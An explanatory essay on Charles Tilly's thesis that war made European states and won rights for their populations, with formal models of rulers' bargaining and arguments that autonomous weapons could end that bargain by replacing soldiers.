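# Tilly's war-making thesis and states that fight without mass armies

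## Tilly's claim that war made states

Charles Tilly (1929–2008) was an American sociologist and historian who argued that war shaped the governments of modern Europe. European rulers needed soldiers, money and supplies to fight, and their subjects held most of these. In Tilly's account, some of the rights and representative institutions that Europeans came to enjoy were concessions rulers made to get these resources. Some writers on AI expect this bargain to lapse when machines do the fighting, because states would no longer need their people for war. Whether they are right depends partly on what Tilly claimed, which is more complicated than the usual version of his argument.

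A mass army enrols a large share of the adult population, usually by conscription. An uncrewed system is a vehicle, aircraft or vessel with no person aboard, whether somebody steers it from a distance or it acts on its own. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many uncrewed systems are not autonomous weapons. For example, a remotely piloted aircraft keeps its pilot out of danger on the ground, but the military still has to employ that pilot.

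### Tilly and his main texts

Tilly had some practical knowledge of war from serving as paymaster of a US Navy amphibious squadron during the Korean War. He took a doctorate in sociology at Harvard in 1958 and later taught at Michigan, the New School and Columbia. Van der Linden (2009), in *Charles Tilly's Historical Sociology*, ranked him among the greatest sociologists of the decades after 1950.

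Tilly's work on war and the state began in 1969, when the Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, invited him to bring together European historians to test theories of political development against Europe's past. He edited the resulting volume, *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, which was published in 1975. Popular theories at the time tended to assume that modernizing countries were all developing toward the same outcome. According to *Charles Tilly*, an article on his career, the volume contradicted much of that.

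Ten years later, in a short and deliberately provocative essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compared governments to protection rackets. His 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States, AD 990–1990*, gives the full historical treatment. Most social scientists remember all this work by one line, "war made the state, and the state made war."

### Governments as protection rackets

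Tilly distinguished the comforting sense of "protection" from the ominous one by where the danger comes from. Someone who shields people from a danger he does not control is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors. A racketeer "creates a threat and then charges for its reduction", like a local strongman who takes money from shopkeepers in return for not smashing their windows.

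By that test many governments run rackets. They provoke foreign wars or invent the threat of them, and their own taxes and repression are often the largest danger to their citizens' livelihoods. Tilly meant the comparison as a starting point, not as a charge that every general and statesman was a thief. He thought that describing rulers as coercive, self-seeking entrepreneurs fitted the European record of the past few centuries far better than accounts that treated the state as a contract among its citizens, a business with willing customers, or the product of shared norms.

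Tilly took the economics of his argument from Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice who had described governments as sellers of protection to people who might not want it. In Lane's model, if a prince needs to spend 50 million pounds on armed force to hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects, and he collects 75 million in taxes, the remaining 25 million is his profit, which Lane called tribute. A subject can gain too. If a merchant pays 10 pounds in tax for safe access to world markets while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, the merchant gains a 5-pound advantage, which Lane called protection rent.

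The size of the tribute depends on who controls the government. If citizens controlled it, they would keep both costs and tribute low. A self-interested monarch would maximize the tribute. Officials who owned the government, as in a military junta, would also inflate their own wages.

Tilly found the model useful but objected in particular to Lane's treatment of taxpayers as customers. Lane's reason was that they could always refuse to pay and take the consequences, but customers are not normally punished for declining to buy. The model also gives a prince no reason to move from the price he prefers towards the price his subjects would choose. In Tilly's account, subjects have to bring about that change themselves by resisting.

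### Four uses of state force

Lane's idea of protection also lumped together several different jobs. Tilly divided what states do with organized violence into four activities:

- **War making** is eliminating or neutralizing rivals outside the state's own territory. Brandenburg-Prussia, with a small population, built an army to match those of its larger neighbours.
- **State making** is doing the same to rivals inside the territory. From the 1620s Louis XIII of France, on the advice of his minister Richelieu, systematically destroyed the castles of rebel lords.
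- **Protection** is eliminating or neutralizing the enemies of the state's clients, meaning the groups whose support it relies on. Portugal tried, without success, to bar the Mediterranean to its merchants' competitors in the spice trade.
- **Extraction** is acquiring the means to carry out the other three. Denmark, sitting astride the entrance to the Baltic, could profit from customs on the trade that passed.

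Extraction is the activity that connects war to the population. A state at war has to extract the means of war: men, arms, food, lodging, transport and supplies, or the money to buy them. It can get them by plunder, tribute or regular taxation, and the method makes a large difference to the people who supply them.

Each activity left an organization behind, and as a rule the more the activity cost, the larger the organization. Prussia's effort produced an immense bureaucracy that militarized much of German social life. Holland raised high taxes with a small fiscal apparatus because its rich, commercial economy made the money easier to collect. Protection left courts and representative assemblies, through which the protected groups could claim what the state owed them. In the earlier centuries these groups were few, mostly landlords, churchmen and the monarch's armed retainers.

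### Building states and conceding rights

Discussions of Tilly's thesis often combine two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The state-building claim is that war produced the organizations of the modern state. The concessions claim is that extracting resources for war led rulers to grant their populations rights, protection or representation.

Most of Tilly's 1985 essay is about state-building. A lord who fights successfully needs more money and men, so he acquires tax collectors, accountants, courts and police, and these make him better at extracting resources for the next war. France's debt shows how much money war required. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent. By 1595 the national debt had reached 300 million francs, and when Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, roughly eighteen years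 of royal revenue. In Britain, taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Debt and taxes rarely returned to their prewar levels in peacetime.

Tilly argued that rulers fought to check or overcome their competitors. In his account, they did not set out to create national states and usually did not foresee them, and the tax office and the exchequer were by-products of their wars.

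State-building is also central to the 1990 book, but the popular summary of it as "more war, more state" is wrong, as the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva (2013) argued. In the book, Tilly asks why Europe had so many different kinds of state for so long, and why they eventually converged on variants of one kind. Stuurman (1995), reviewing the book in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, puts the number of independent political units at more than 1,000 around the year 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century. Rulers in regions with few cities relied mainly on coercion, while city-states relied on capital. The states that outlasted both kinds had plenty of people and money, and a government able to use them together. A war could weaken a particular government without contradicting this account.

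Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues call Tilly's state-building claim controversial, and set out to test it on the territorial expansion of early modern states. Such a test can show whether war made states larger, but not whether it led them to treat their people better.

The concessions claim is the one that matters for the question about machines because it concerns responsiveness, the degree to which a government's decisions follow the interests and wishes of its population. A government with a large tax office and a capable police force can be very responsive or hardly responsive at all. If war built only institutions like these, people's rights never came from war, and taking people out of it would not remove a source of those rights.

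Tilly gave the concessions claim much less room, with one short paragraph near the end of the 1985 essay and a few remarks elsewhere. He wrote that when ordinary people resisted vigorously, authorities conceded "guarantees of rights, representative institutions, courts of appeal", which then limited what rulers could do in later wars. He put the claim more plainly a decade later in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*. There he argued that the social bases of democracy grew partly as by-products of expanding military activity, in which rulers "found themselves obliged to bargain with their civilian populations" for manpower and the other means of war.

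The essay gives little support for either claim. Tilly himself wrote that it offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". It grew out of his historical research, chiefly on France after 1600, and he described it as a deliberate step away from that research to look at the theory. He also warned that nobody could simply infer the future of the poorer countries of his day from Europe's past. The same warning seems to apply to inferring the future of automated armies from that past.

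The 1990 book contains far more history, and its concessions claim drew criticism. Stuurman accepted much of Tilly's account of state-building, including the part superior military power played in the victory of the large territorial states, but he did not accept that the rising cost of war explains parliaments. In seventeenth-century France, enormous military efforts weakened representative institutions. In Prussia, military expansion prepared the way for absolutism, and parliamentary government became secure in Germany only after defeat in two world wars. Even England fits the claim badly, since its Parliament owed much to disputes over law and religion, and in the seventeenth century the parliamentary side benefited from the absence of a standing army. Representative institutions were also medieval, older than the expensive wars that were supposed to explain them, and in most of Europe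 they declined between 1500 and 1800.

Tilly had anticipated some of this. He acknowledged in the book that bargaining could range from privileges for those who co-operated to "massive armed repression", and that the rulers of France and Prussia bypassed most of their old assemblies for several centuries. Stuurman replied that a concept of bargaining that includes massive repression no longer means anything.

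He has a point, because France and Prussia contradict the concessions claim if it is read as a rule that more war brings more representation. The narrower version in Tilly's 1985 essay holds up better. There, concessions depend on vigorous resistance, and their size depends on whether the resisters have powerful allies. Tilly's example was England, where many of the gentry turned against Charles I and the revolution of 1640 changed political institutions far more than any of the rebellions under the Tudors. So a ruler's need for people was never enough by itself to win them concessions. They also had to be able to refuse, and a king with enough troops could sometimes take what he wanted.

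Soldiers were only one of the things rulers needed. In the 1995 article, Tilly listed what the different parts of democracy depend on. Large-scale recruitment from the home population appears only as a condition of broad citizenship, meaning that many people hold enforceable rights. The part closest to responsiveness is binding consultation, the requirement that a government consult its citizens about its personnel and policies. For this he named representation in decisions about taxes, civilian control of the military, and extensive taxation at home, as opposed to state revenue drawn directly from exports. By this account, a government that replaces its soldiers with machines loses one of its reasons for broad citizenship, but it still has to fund the machines, and most governments get their money by taxing their own people.

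## How rulers' need for soldiers and money produced rights

Tilly argues that rulers bargained for the means of war by granting concessions, such as a vote, a court of appeal, a limit on taxes or a pension. Threats often forced the exchange, and the two sides rarely wrote it down as a bargain.

### From a threatened ruler to a lasting institution

A ruler bargains with his subjects when a rival threatens him, because he will give up a good deal to avoid losing territory, revenue or his throne. Tilly argued that before the twentieth century, a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear.

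Rulers in danger of war need soldiers and money, and how much they need depends on how armies fight. *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020), citing the political scientist Samuel Finer, reports that France called up 65,000 troops for its campaigns in 1498, 440,000 in 1691 and 700,000 in 1812. Rulers had long hired much of their armed force. Tilly wrote in his 1995 article that mercenaries became less attractive as armies and navies grew after about 1750, and that rulers turned to their own populations for troops and for the taxes to pay them.

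Because most people would rather keep their sons and their money, ordinary Europeans and their patrons resisted war taxes, conscription, the seizure of goods and restrictions on trade, sometimes by open rebellion and sometimes by delaying. Soldiers can also obey the summons and then desert or fight badly, which leaves the ruler with few effective troops.

The ruler can then use force or offer compensation. Force takes men away from the front to search barns, guard recruits and hunt deserters. Cash compensation is hard for a government that is already borrowing to fight. Granting a right may cost the treasury little, at least at first, which makes it an attractive alternative. In Tilly's account, rulers used repression, persuasion and bargaining side by side.

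A settlement could outlast the war that produced it if both sides had some reason to keep it. A court that hears complaints about tax assessments, for example, protects taxpayers and makes the next round of collection easier for the ruler. Tilly thought citizenship came out of many such settlements. He defined it as a continuing series of transactions in which a state and its members hold enforceable rights and obligations towards each other.

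Recruiting soldiers at home also made it harder for them to live by preying on the population, so governments built separate systems to house and supply them. The army came to depend on money that legislatures voted and on civilian officials who handled its finance and planning. As a result, a larger army often had less independent political power than a smaller one, which Tilly called "a wonderful irony".

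### France: votes for men who could be called to fight

Before 1789 the French monarchy governed indirectly, through provincial estates, town corporations, guilds, nobles, judges who owned their offices and financiers who collected the taxes. Louis XIII and Louis XIV sold or leased many privileges for cash advances that paid for their wars. These sales were also bargains over the means of war, but they gave rights only to people who could afford them. In Tilly's view, indirect rule kept everyone outside a small, connected elite from becoming a citizen.

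The revolutionary government needed far more people. By April 1793 it had gone to war with Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Holland and Sardinia. In the autumn of 1792 it had abolished the distinction between "active" citizens, independent male taxpayers who could vote, and "passive" ones, who could not. It did so mainly on the ground that men liable for military service should help elect the government they risked their lives for. Wage-earners without property could now vote if they swore to defend the nation and its constitution. Women, servants, vagabonds and criminals still could not. The National Guard, a citizen militia, admitted poorer men in the same period because the government needed every supporter it could arm.

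France in 1792 came close to explicitly trading votes for military service, but the trade did not make people willing to serve. In March 1793 the government ordered a great levy of troops. Each locality had to fill a quota with volunteers or by election or lot, and men could still buy a replacement. The Vendée, in the west, rose in revolt. At Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd gathered the day before the villagers were due to choose their recruits and called for the death of the "patriots", the regime's active supporters, because they were exposing citizens to the risk of death. The authorities ordered at least 200 National Guards to the village, at the villagers' expense. Between 1798 and 1805 almost every department south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least 30 percent of its conscripts as missing.

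The regime had exempted its own officials from service, which made the levy look unjust, and many villagers rejected its new state church. A concession makes people willing to serve only if they value it, and a vote is not worth much to a man who thinks the government is corrupt and wants nothing to do with it.

The revolutionaries also replaced indirect rule with direct rule, a standard hierarchy of officials that ran from the national legislature down to the local commune. Tilly thought strong citizenship depended on this, since it brought ordinary people into contact with the state instead of with a lord or a guild. Direct rule made general rights possible, but it also made people easier to police, and so made it easier to take things from them by force. Policing became easier still after 1799, when Joseph Fouché built up a national police system.

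The wide suffrage did not last. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, point out that the constitution of 1793, which accompanied the mass levy and provided for universal suffrage, never took effect. Manhood suffrage returned for good only in 1848. By then France had long since gone back to a fairly small professional army, and it did not readopt universal conscription until the 1870s. The events of 1792 fit the mechanism well, but lasting manhood suffrage came in a revolution, when the government had no mass army to motivate.

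### Prussia: a bargain with the landlords

In Prussia the state bargained with the landlords, and the peasants suffered for it. No European monarch before the French Revolution could afford enough officials to reach every subject, so all of them ruled through local magnates. In Prussia these were the Junkers, the noble landowners of the east. They had wide discretion on their own lands and could call on the government's force, though they were not officials in the full sense. Kings across Europe secured the loyalty of such men with tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury. In 1653 the nobles of Brandenburg granted the Elector Frederick William money for an army, and he confirmed their privileges, including their authority over the peasants on their estates.

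Tilly's 1985 essay allows for deals like this. State managers allied with particular classes, whose members lent money or helped keep everybody else obedient in return for protection against their own rivals and enemies. Where a population was divided into hostile classes, a state that favoured one of them reduced the protection of the others. The peasants supplied labour and recruits, but their landlords received the concession. Tilly expected this pattern in regions of large noble estates, such as Hungary. In commercial regions such as Holland, the merchants who already ran the cities had much more say.

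After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, the government abolished serfdom (1807) and created elected municipal bodies. A law of 1814 then required five years in the army, two of them in the reserve, followed by fourteen in the militia. Ticchi and Vindigni, drawing on several historians, interpret the reforms as concessions made to obtain a mass army whose soldiers would fight with some conviction. Prussia gave these soldiers personal freedom but very little political power. Its voting system, which weighted votes by wealth, survived until the end of the First World War, even though Germany had by then built the most comprehensive social insurance in the world. A government can therefore reward military service with benefits without becoming much more responsive.

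### Six conditions for a concession

The bargain can fail at any of its steps. A ruler will concede rights in exchange for the means of war only if six conditions hold, at least to some degree:

1. Losing a war is costly to the ruler. Someone who expects to keep his throne and his income after a defeat has little reason to pay for victory.
2. People outside government hold means the ruler needs. These may be soldiers, money, food, credit or skills. A ruler who lives off an export such as oil needs less from his subjects.
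3. They can withhold them or serve badly. The missing conscripts of southern France could do this, and so can a banker who refuses a loan.
4. Taking by force costs more than conceding. A government can afford to send 200 guards to one village like Seysses, but not to every village in the country.
5. The holders can act together. Prussian nobles could negotiate as a body with their prince. Their serfs had no comparable way to make a joint demand.
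6. No other supplier exists. Foreign mercenaries, an ally's subsidies or a machine may all take the place of the ruler's own people.

Economists call the alternative in condition 6 an outside option, meaning what a party can do if the two sides don't reach a bargain. A ruler with a poor outside option still has reason to make concessions. If mercenaries cost three times as much as willing subjects, the subjects can ask for quite a lot before the ruler turns to mercenaries.

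The conditions can also hold for one means of war but not another, so a government may still depend on taxpayers for money even if it finds a substitute for its soldiers.

### Assemblies older than mass armies

Mass conscription cannot have created Europe's representative assemblies because, as Stuurman objected, they were medieval. Some scholars go further and credit strong rulers with creating them, arguing that only a powerful king could make the great lords attend. This is a problem for condition 4, because a ruler strong enough to compel his lords should have had less need to concede anything to them.

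Medieval rulers needed money for war long before they needed mass armies, so the dates alone do little to undermine the mechanism. Tilly noted that until the sixteenth century the English expected their kings to live on revenue from their own property and to levy taxes only for war. A king who wanted to fight, even with a small army, had to get extra money from the people who had it.

The part about strong rulers is more damaging. If kings summoned assemblies because they were strong enough to, and did so to govern more conveniently, the bargain does not explain how assemblies began. It may still explain what became of them afterwards. A king who regularly gathers the people who hold money makes it easier for them to act together (condition 5). In 1789 the French crown convened the Estates General, an old body that had rarely met. Part of it turned itself into a national assembly and established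 rights for large numbers of men.

The decline of other assemblies after 1500 is harder to explain. Brian Downing, whose work Ticchi and Vindigni discuss, argued that the wars of the period destroyed continental parliaments that held the seeds of modern democracy. Ticchi and Vindigni reply that the armies of the time were professional, so their theory of mass armies does not apply. Rulers did have other suppliers of soldiers. According to Duck of Minerva, freelance companies and military entrepreneurs were more efficient at producing violence than sovereigns between about 1350 and 1650. But rulers had to pay the soldiers they hired, so the reply does not explain why taxpayers also lost their assemblies. Part of the explanation, at least in France, is that kings raised money by selling privileges to a few people, so they did not have to ask the wider population for it.

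The mechanism therefore explains the origins of assemblies poorly. It is better at explaining when wars widened rights or preserved an existing assembly, and when they did the opposite.

### The vote as a promise to soldiers

Two formal models describe something close to this bargain. In one, Ticchi and Vindigni try to explain why an elite would give the vote to people who are likely to tax it. They argue that soldiers fight hard only if they expect a reward afterwards, but can't trust the elite's promises because it has a strong incentive to break them once the war is over.

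The model has a rich minority, which governs at the start, and a poorer majority, which does all the fighting. The country is at war, in an unstable peace just after a war, or in a stable peace, when another war is less likely. The country wins a war if enough citizens fight hard. Otherwise, an enemy takes a fixed share of everybody's income from then on. Fighting hard is a burden to the soldier, and the state catches only some of the men who shirk. Those it catches lose all later payments from the government, so the prospect of generous payments keeps the others fighting.

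In the model, the elite can concede nothing and lose the war, keep power and promise to redistribute income, or promise citizens the vote. The vote has to wait until the war is over because the model rules out regime changes during the fighting. If citizens get the vote, they tax at the highest workable rate and share the revenue equally.

Let H be a rich household's income, Y average income, t the highest workable tax rate and d the share of income that an enemy would take. Democracy then costs the rich household t(H − Y) in each period, and defeat costs it dH. With made-up values of H = 100, Y = 40 and t = 0.3, democracy costs 18, so the elite would rather share power than lose the war whenever defeat would take more than 18 percent of its income.

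That is not enough to make the promise believable, because the elite could win the war and then go back on its word. The citizens would respond by not fighting in the next war, but how much this matters to the elite depends on how soon that war is likely to come. Suppose that the chance of war in the following period is one half just after a war and one tenth in a stable peace, and that the elite values each future period at 90 percent of the one before. With the same incomes, the model's equations imply that the elite would break its promise if defeat would take less than about 30 percent. In that case, the soldiers would foresee this and not fight in the first place.

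A promise of redistribution without the vote is harder for the elite to keep than a promise of the vote, because the elite has to keep paying through long periods of peace, when war seems remote and it is tempting to stop. It has to grant the vote only once, right after a war, when the danger is still fresh. After that, the citizens set the taxes themselves.

The main result is that the elite extends the vote only when the threat is moderate and soldiers need a strong inducement to fight. If the threat is small, the elite concedes nothing. If it is very large, soldiers believe the elite's promise of redistribution, because the elite will be afraid to stop paying even in peacetime, and so it keeps its power. If soldiers need little inducement, the elite never extends the vote.

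Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany, exposed on all sides, got social insurance before democracy, while Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, widened the vote. These cases fit the argument less well than they seem to, because the size of the threat is judged from geography and not measured. The Kaiser also promised equal suffrage in Prussia in 1917, in the middle of a war that was going badly, which is hard to explain if a very large threat makes the vote unnecessary.

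Ticchi and Vindigni stress that the theory applies only to wars between mass armies. If machines could win a war whatever the citizens did, the elite in the model would have no reason to offer soldiers money or the vote. A country that was already a democracy would remain one, but only because the model assumes that an elite that has given up power can never regain it.

### Public goods for mass armies

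Alesina and colleagues ask how a government gets conscripts to fight hard. In their model, two countries go to war, and a small elite in each controls the tax revenue. The elite can keep this money or spend it on public goods such as roads and schools. In peacetime, an elite this small keeps everything. In wartime, citizens cannot refuse to serve, but they choose how hard to fight, and each country's chance of winning depends on its army's share of the total effort. The defeated country loses its government, revenue and public goods.

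The elite can reward its soldiers with a share of the enemy's revenue if they win. It can also provide public goods at home, which the soldiers will fight to keep. Soldiers have to divide money among themselves, but a public good such as a road is worth as much to each citizen however large the army is. A prize of 100 million gives each soldier 10,000 in an army of 10,000, but only 100 in an army of a million.

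The elite switches from money to public goods when the share of citizens in the army reaches

(1 − θs) / (qθ(1 − aΔ)).

Here q is the number of ordinary citizens and s is the size of the elite. θ is the value of one unit of public goods to someone in the capital, and aΔ is the part of that value the average citizen loses by living far away or having different tastes. The elite pays soldiers money and provides no public goods below the cutoff, but switches from money to public goods above it. The cutoff is lower where people value public goods highly or have similar tastes, so public goods come sooner there. As armies grow, the elite has to give away more and ends up worse off.

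The elite can also get more effort from soldiers without giving them anything of value, by spending money on propaganda that makes life under the enemy look worse than it would be. In the model, this propaganda takes the place of public goods, and it appeals most to governments that have little tax revenue or face an enemy that provides a lot for its people. A ruler who can frighten people into fighting does not have to offer them much, so the need for soldiers becomes less likely to produce concessions.

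When technology shrinks the army below the cutoff, the model implies that the elite will stop providing public goods and go back to paying a small force in cash. Alesina and colleagues apply the model to the period from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century and do not draw this conclusion about present-day states, though they note that precision weapons have since pushed rich countries towards smaller, professional armies. In one extension, they add military equipment that makes it easier for soldiers to fight hard, and the cutoff remains. But victory still depends only on soldiers' effort, so the model does not cover machines that fight in their place.

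In this model, the government concedes roads and schools, but no one gets a vote. In both models, the government can always collect its taxes, so they cover the bargain over soldiers but not the one over money.

### How a substitute changes the price of consent

A machine does not have to be cheaper than a willing soldier to end a bargain. The following illustration uses invented prices.

A ruler needs 200,000 soldiers who will turn up, stay and fight. If he uses force, each one costs him 40,000, including guards and replacements for deserters. If people serve willingly, each costs 25,000. A forced army costs 8 billion and a willing one 5 billion, so consent saves him 3 billion. The people ask for rights that would cost him 2 billion. He grants them and is still 1 billion better off.

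Now suppose the ruler can buy a machine that does the work of one effective soldier for 30,000. An army of machines costs 6 billion, so consent would save him only 1 billion, while the rights would cost him 2 billion. He therefore refuses to grant the rights and buys the machines. Each machine costs 5,000 less than a willing soldier, who costs 25,000 in wages and supplies and another 10,000 in rights.

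In general, the ruler grants rights only if they cost him less than N × (b − w), where N is the number of soldiers he needs, w is the cost of a willing soldier, and b is the cost of his best alternative, whether a forced soldier or a machine. If a machine costs 30,000, the people can still win something that costs the ruler less than 1 billion. They might get a pension but not the vote. Their bargaining power as soldiers disappears only when a machine costs no more than 25,000.

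The result holds only if machines do the soldier's whole job. If running ten machines still required two skilled people, those people could withhold their work, and b would have to include whatever it took to satisfy them.

### Rights that people already have

The people in the example started with no rights. Where people already have rights, the ruler also has to consider the cost of revocation, which is what a government would lose or spend by taking back a right it has granted.

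With the rights in place and a willing army, the ruler spends 7 billion. If he abolishes the rights and buys machines at 30,000 each, he spends 6 billion. He saves 1 billion by abolishing the rights, so they survive if taking them back costs more than that. The table shows the same calculation, in billions, for other machine prices.

| Price of one machine | Cheapest army, without the rights | Cheapest army, plus the rights | Gain from revoking them |
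|---|---|---|---|
| No machine for sale | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 35,000 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The ruler gains at most 2 billion from revoking the rights, however cheap the machines become, because the rights cost him only that much. If revoking them would cost more than that, he leaves them in place even when he no longer needs any soldiers. Cheap machines can therefore prevent new rights in one country without affecting the same rights in a country that granted them long ago.

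The two models make opposite assumptions about how hard it is for an elite to withdraw what it has granted. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite can never take back the vote. In the model of Alesina and colleagues, the elite decides on public goods afresh for a given war, unconstrained by any earlier settlement. Real governments fall somewhere in between. Tilly wrote that agreements on protection left European rulers vulnerable "to courts, to assemblies, to withdrawals of credit, services, and expertise". A government that abolishes elections may face strikes, unpaid taxes and nervous lenders, which cost it money whether or not it needs soldiers.

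New rights are probably easier to take back than old ones, because fewer people and organizations have come to rely on them. French men lost the wide suffrage of 1792 within a few years, but the suffrage of 1848 survived with only minor infringements. War can also make rights easier to revoke. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, found that since 1948 the outbreak of conflict has caused a large and lasting decline in democracy, though only in some settings, such as civil wars and conflicts that the government won. The decline came through measures such as censorship, purges of judges and the suspension of constitutions, which remove some of the means people would use to defend their rights.

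## The argument that autonomous weapons end the bargain

Several writers have argued that ordinary people will lose political power once machines do the fighting. They disagree about why governments ever answered to their people, and few of them spell out every step. The argument needs four premises:

1. Governments grant and respect rights because they need their people. People must hold something the government wants (condition 2) and be able to refuse it or supply it badly (condition 3).
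2. War was a main source of that need. Defeat was costly to rulers (condition 1), and only their own subjects could supply enough soldiers to prevent it (conditions 2 and 6).
3. Machines will replace soldiers. A machine is another supplier, so condition 6 fails. A soldier who deserts then does the government little harm, which makes condition 3 matter less.
4. Nothing else will replace the lost pressure. People's taxes, work and skills must leave them too little to bargain with, either because the government no longer needs these things (condition 2) or because people cannot withhold them together (conditions 3 and 5).

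The conclusion is that governments will become less responsive. The argument does not depend on a change in condition 4, that taking by force costs more than conceding. Several writers add that machines will also make force cheaper, a separate claim that strengthens their case.

The first premise is false if it covers every right. Stuurman pointed out that the English Parliament owed much to disputes over law and religion. A more defensible premise is that governments' need for people was one important reason for rights among several. But that premise supports only a weaker conclusion, because the other reasons would remain.

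Replacing soldiers is also partly a choice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through. Governments could agree to limit autonomous weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want arms control to address, among other things, the gradual loss of human influence to AI. Still, a government that fears defeat may feel unable to refuse a better weapon.

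The argument's main difficulty is its fourth premise. A government still needs its people if it taxes them to pay for autonomous weapons. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth should expect people to bargain as taxpayers instead of soldiers, and they might do just as well.

### New rights and existing rights

"Less responsive" could mean that people stop winning new rights, or that they lose the ones they have. The four premises support the claim about new rights but do not establish that people would lose existing ones, because a government that no longer needs to grant rights would still have to revoke those it has already granted.

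A king who has no parliament and needs a million conscripts to fight an invasion might have to offer them an elected assembly. If he can buy drones instead, he never has to create one. A democracy that buys the same drones still has elections, and the ministers who would have to cancel them owe their jobs to those elections. Opposition parties, judges and many voters would probably resist.

The argument needs a fifth premise to predict that people will lose existing rights. The premise is that governments will gain more than they lose by taking those rights back. The earlier numerical example showed that cheap machines alone do not guarantee this.

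Writers who expect people to lose existing rights give different reasons for the fifth premise. Some expect machines to make repression easy. Others expect competition between states to gradually weaken democracies, or think that rights granted for military service lose their justification when the service ends.

### Fear of an armed population

The economics writer Noah Smith made an early version of this argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, a Quartz article he later dated to 2013. First Things' *The New Gunpowder* discussed it in March 2014. Smith argued that the gun had given ordinary people power because it was cheap and took only weeks to learn. Military success came to depend on motivating large numbers of them, and even an industrial power found it expensive to fight a population armed with rifles. Even tyrants such as Stalin and Mao had to win people over to stay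 in power.

Smith expected the bargain to end when robot armies became more cost-effective than infantry. After that, popular opinion would not matter, because "the Robot Lords will have the guns". By lords he meant the rich, not necessarily governments. The rich would no longer need workers and would refuse to pay taxes to support the unemployed. Smith thought people should worry more about the rich no longer fearing them than about no longer being needed.

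In Tilly's bargain, a ruler makes concessions because he needs his subjects' help against somebody else, whereas in Smith's article he makes them because his subjects might overthrow him. The fifth premise follows directly from this fear theory, since a government that can easily put down any revolt can also easily take back rights. The theory also makes foreign war unnecessary to the argument, because a country that never fought anyone would face the same danger.

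In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), which Asia Times republished, Smith said the war in Ukraine had vindicated the earlier prediction about drones. The war does support the prediction about weapons, but it has not tested the one about robot-owning tyrants. Smith mentions Tilly only for the state-building claim, and worries mainly that countries will lose wars if they fail to reorganize around AI and drones. Smith also raises the possibility that China's system of censorship is the only way to hold a modern country together, while hoping it is not. If that were true, military competition would favour less free governments whether or not they needed soldiers.

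*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, also links democracy to weapons. It gives three common explanations for the success of modern democracies. First, gunpowder made large numbers of ordinary men more useful than a few armoured horsemen. Second, people pay higher taxes to a state they regard as their own. Third, a movement strong enough to win a civil war can usually win an election instead, so democracies avoid many fights over succession. The essay suggests that smart weapons from automated factories could weaken the first two advantages, because an unpopular government could produce as many weapons as a popular one. Robots might also follow orders that human soldiers would refuse.

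One reader objected that longbows, pikes and gunpowder had been challenging mounted knights since about 1200, and convincingly by about 1500, without bringing democracy. This is a serious problem for any theory that derives rights from the weapon alone, because cheap infantry weapons were in use for centuries before most infantrymen could vote.

Another reader reversed the theory, arguing that untrained peasants are easy to replace, so a ruler has little reason to please them. In this view, liberty comes when the best soldiers are a trained middle class, wealthy and educated enough to organize and so numerous that a vote is the practical way to find out what they want. The heavy infantry of Athens is one example, and a further comment added the skilled rowers of its warships, who came mostly from the middle and lower classes. This explanation fits the six conditions better than Smith's because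 it includes the soldiers' ability to act together and the difficulty of replacing them. It also implies that uncrewed warfare could give skilled drone operators more power, if armies depended on them and they were hard to replace.

Scholars dispute whether fear of revolt produced democracy at all. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews theories of democratization and judges this one unlikely to be the main explanation. Across countries, there is little correlation between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

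Gun ownership is a poor test of this, though, because crowds and strikers can frighten a government without many guns. The same review cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany extended the vote to head off unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform of 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The evidence on gun ownership is therefore much stronger against the claim that private guns protect democracy than against the broader claim that fear of revolt does.

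### The vote as payment for service

Harold James, a Princeton historian, gave a version much closer to Tilly's in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, though he did not name Tilly. James argued that both world wars widened the franchise because soldiers and their families had to be rewarded for their sacrifices. Classical liberals held that a state should not ask people to die for it unless they had some say in its affairs. As machines take over the fighting, James wrote, power is moving away from the people again.

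To explain why, James compared modern citizens to the medieval aristocracy, whose claim to political power rested on fighting. When aristocrats gave up war for life at court, their rule lost its legitimacy. If the comparison holds, it supports the fifth premise, since a right that people earned by fighting would be harder to defend once they stopped fighting.

The comparison is historically weak. French nobles still supplied most of the king's officers in 1789, so they lost their privileges while still serving. Most citizens of democracies today have never been soldiers, but few people think this makes their votes less legitimate. People now defend the right to vote on grounds other than military service, whatever first justified it.

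James also gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who fought in Ukraine with mercenary groups, prisoners and men from outlying regions, and largely spared the populations of Moscow and St Petersburg. A government can reduce its dependence on the people whose anger it fears most by choosing whom to send. Autonomous weapons would make that easier, but a ruler with enough poor or powerless subjects can already do it without them.

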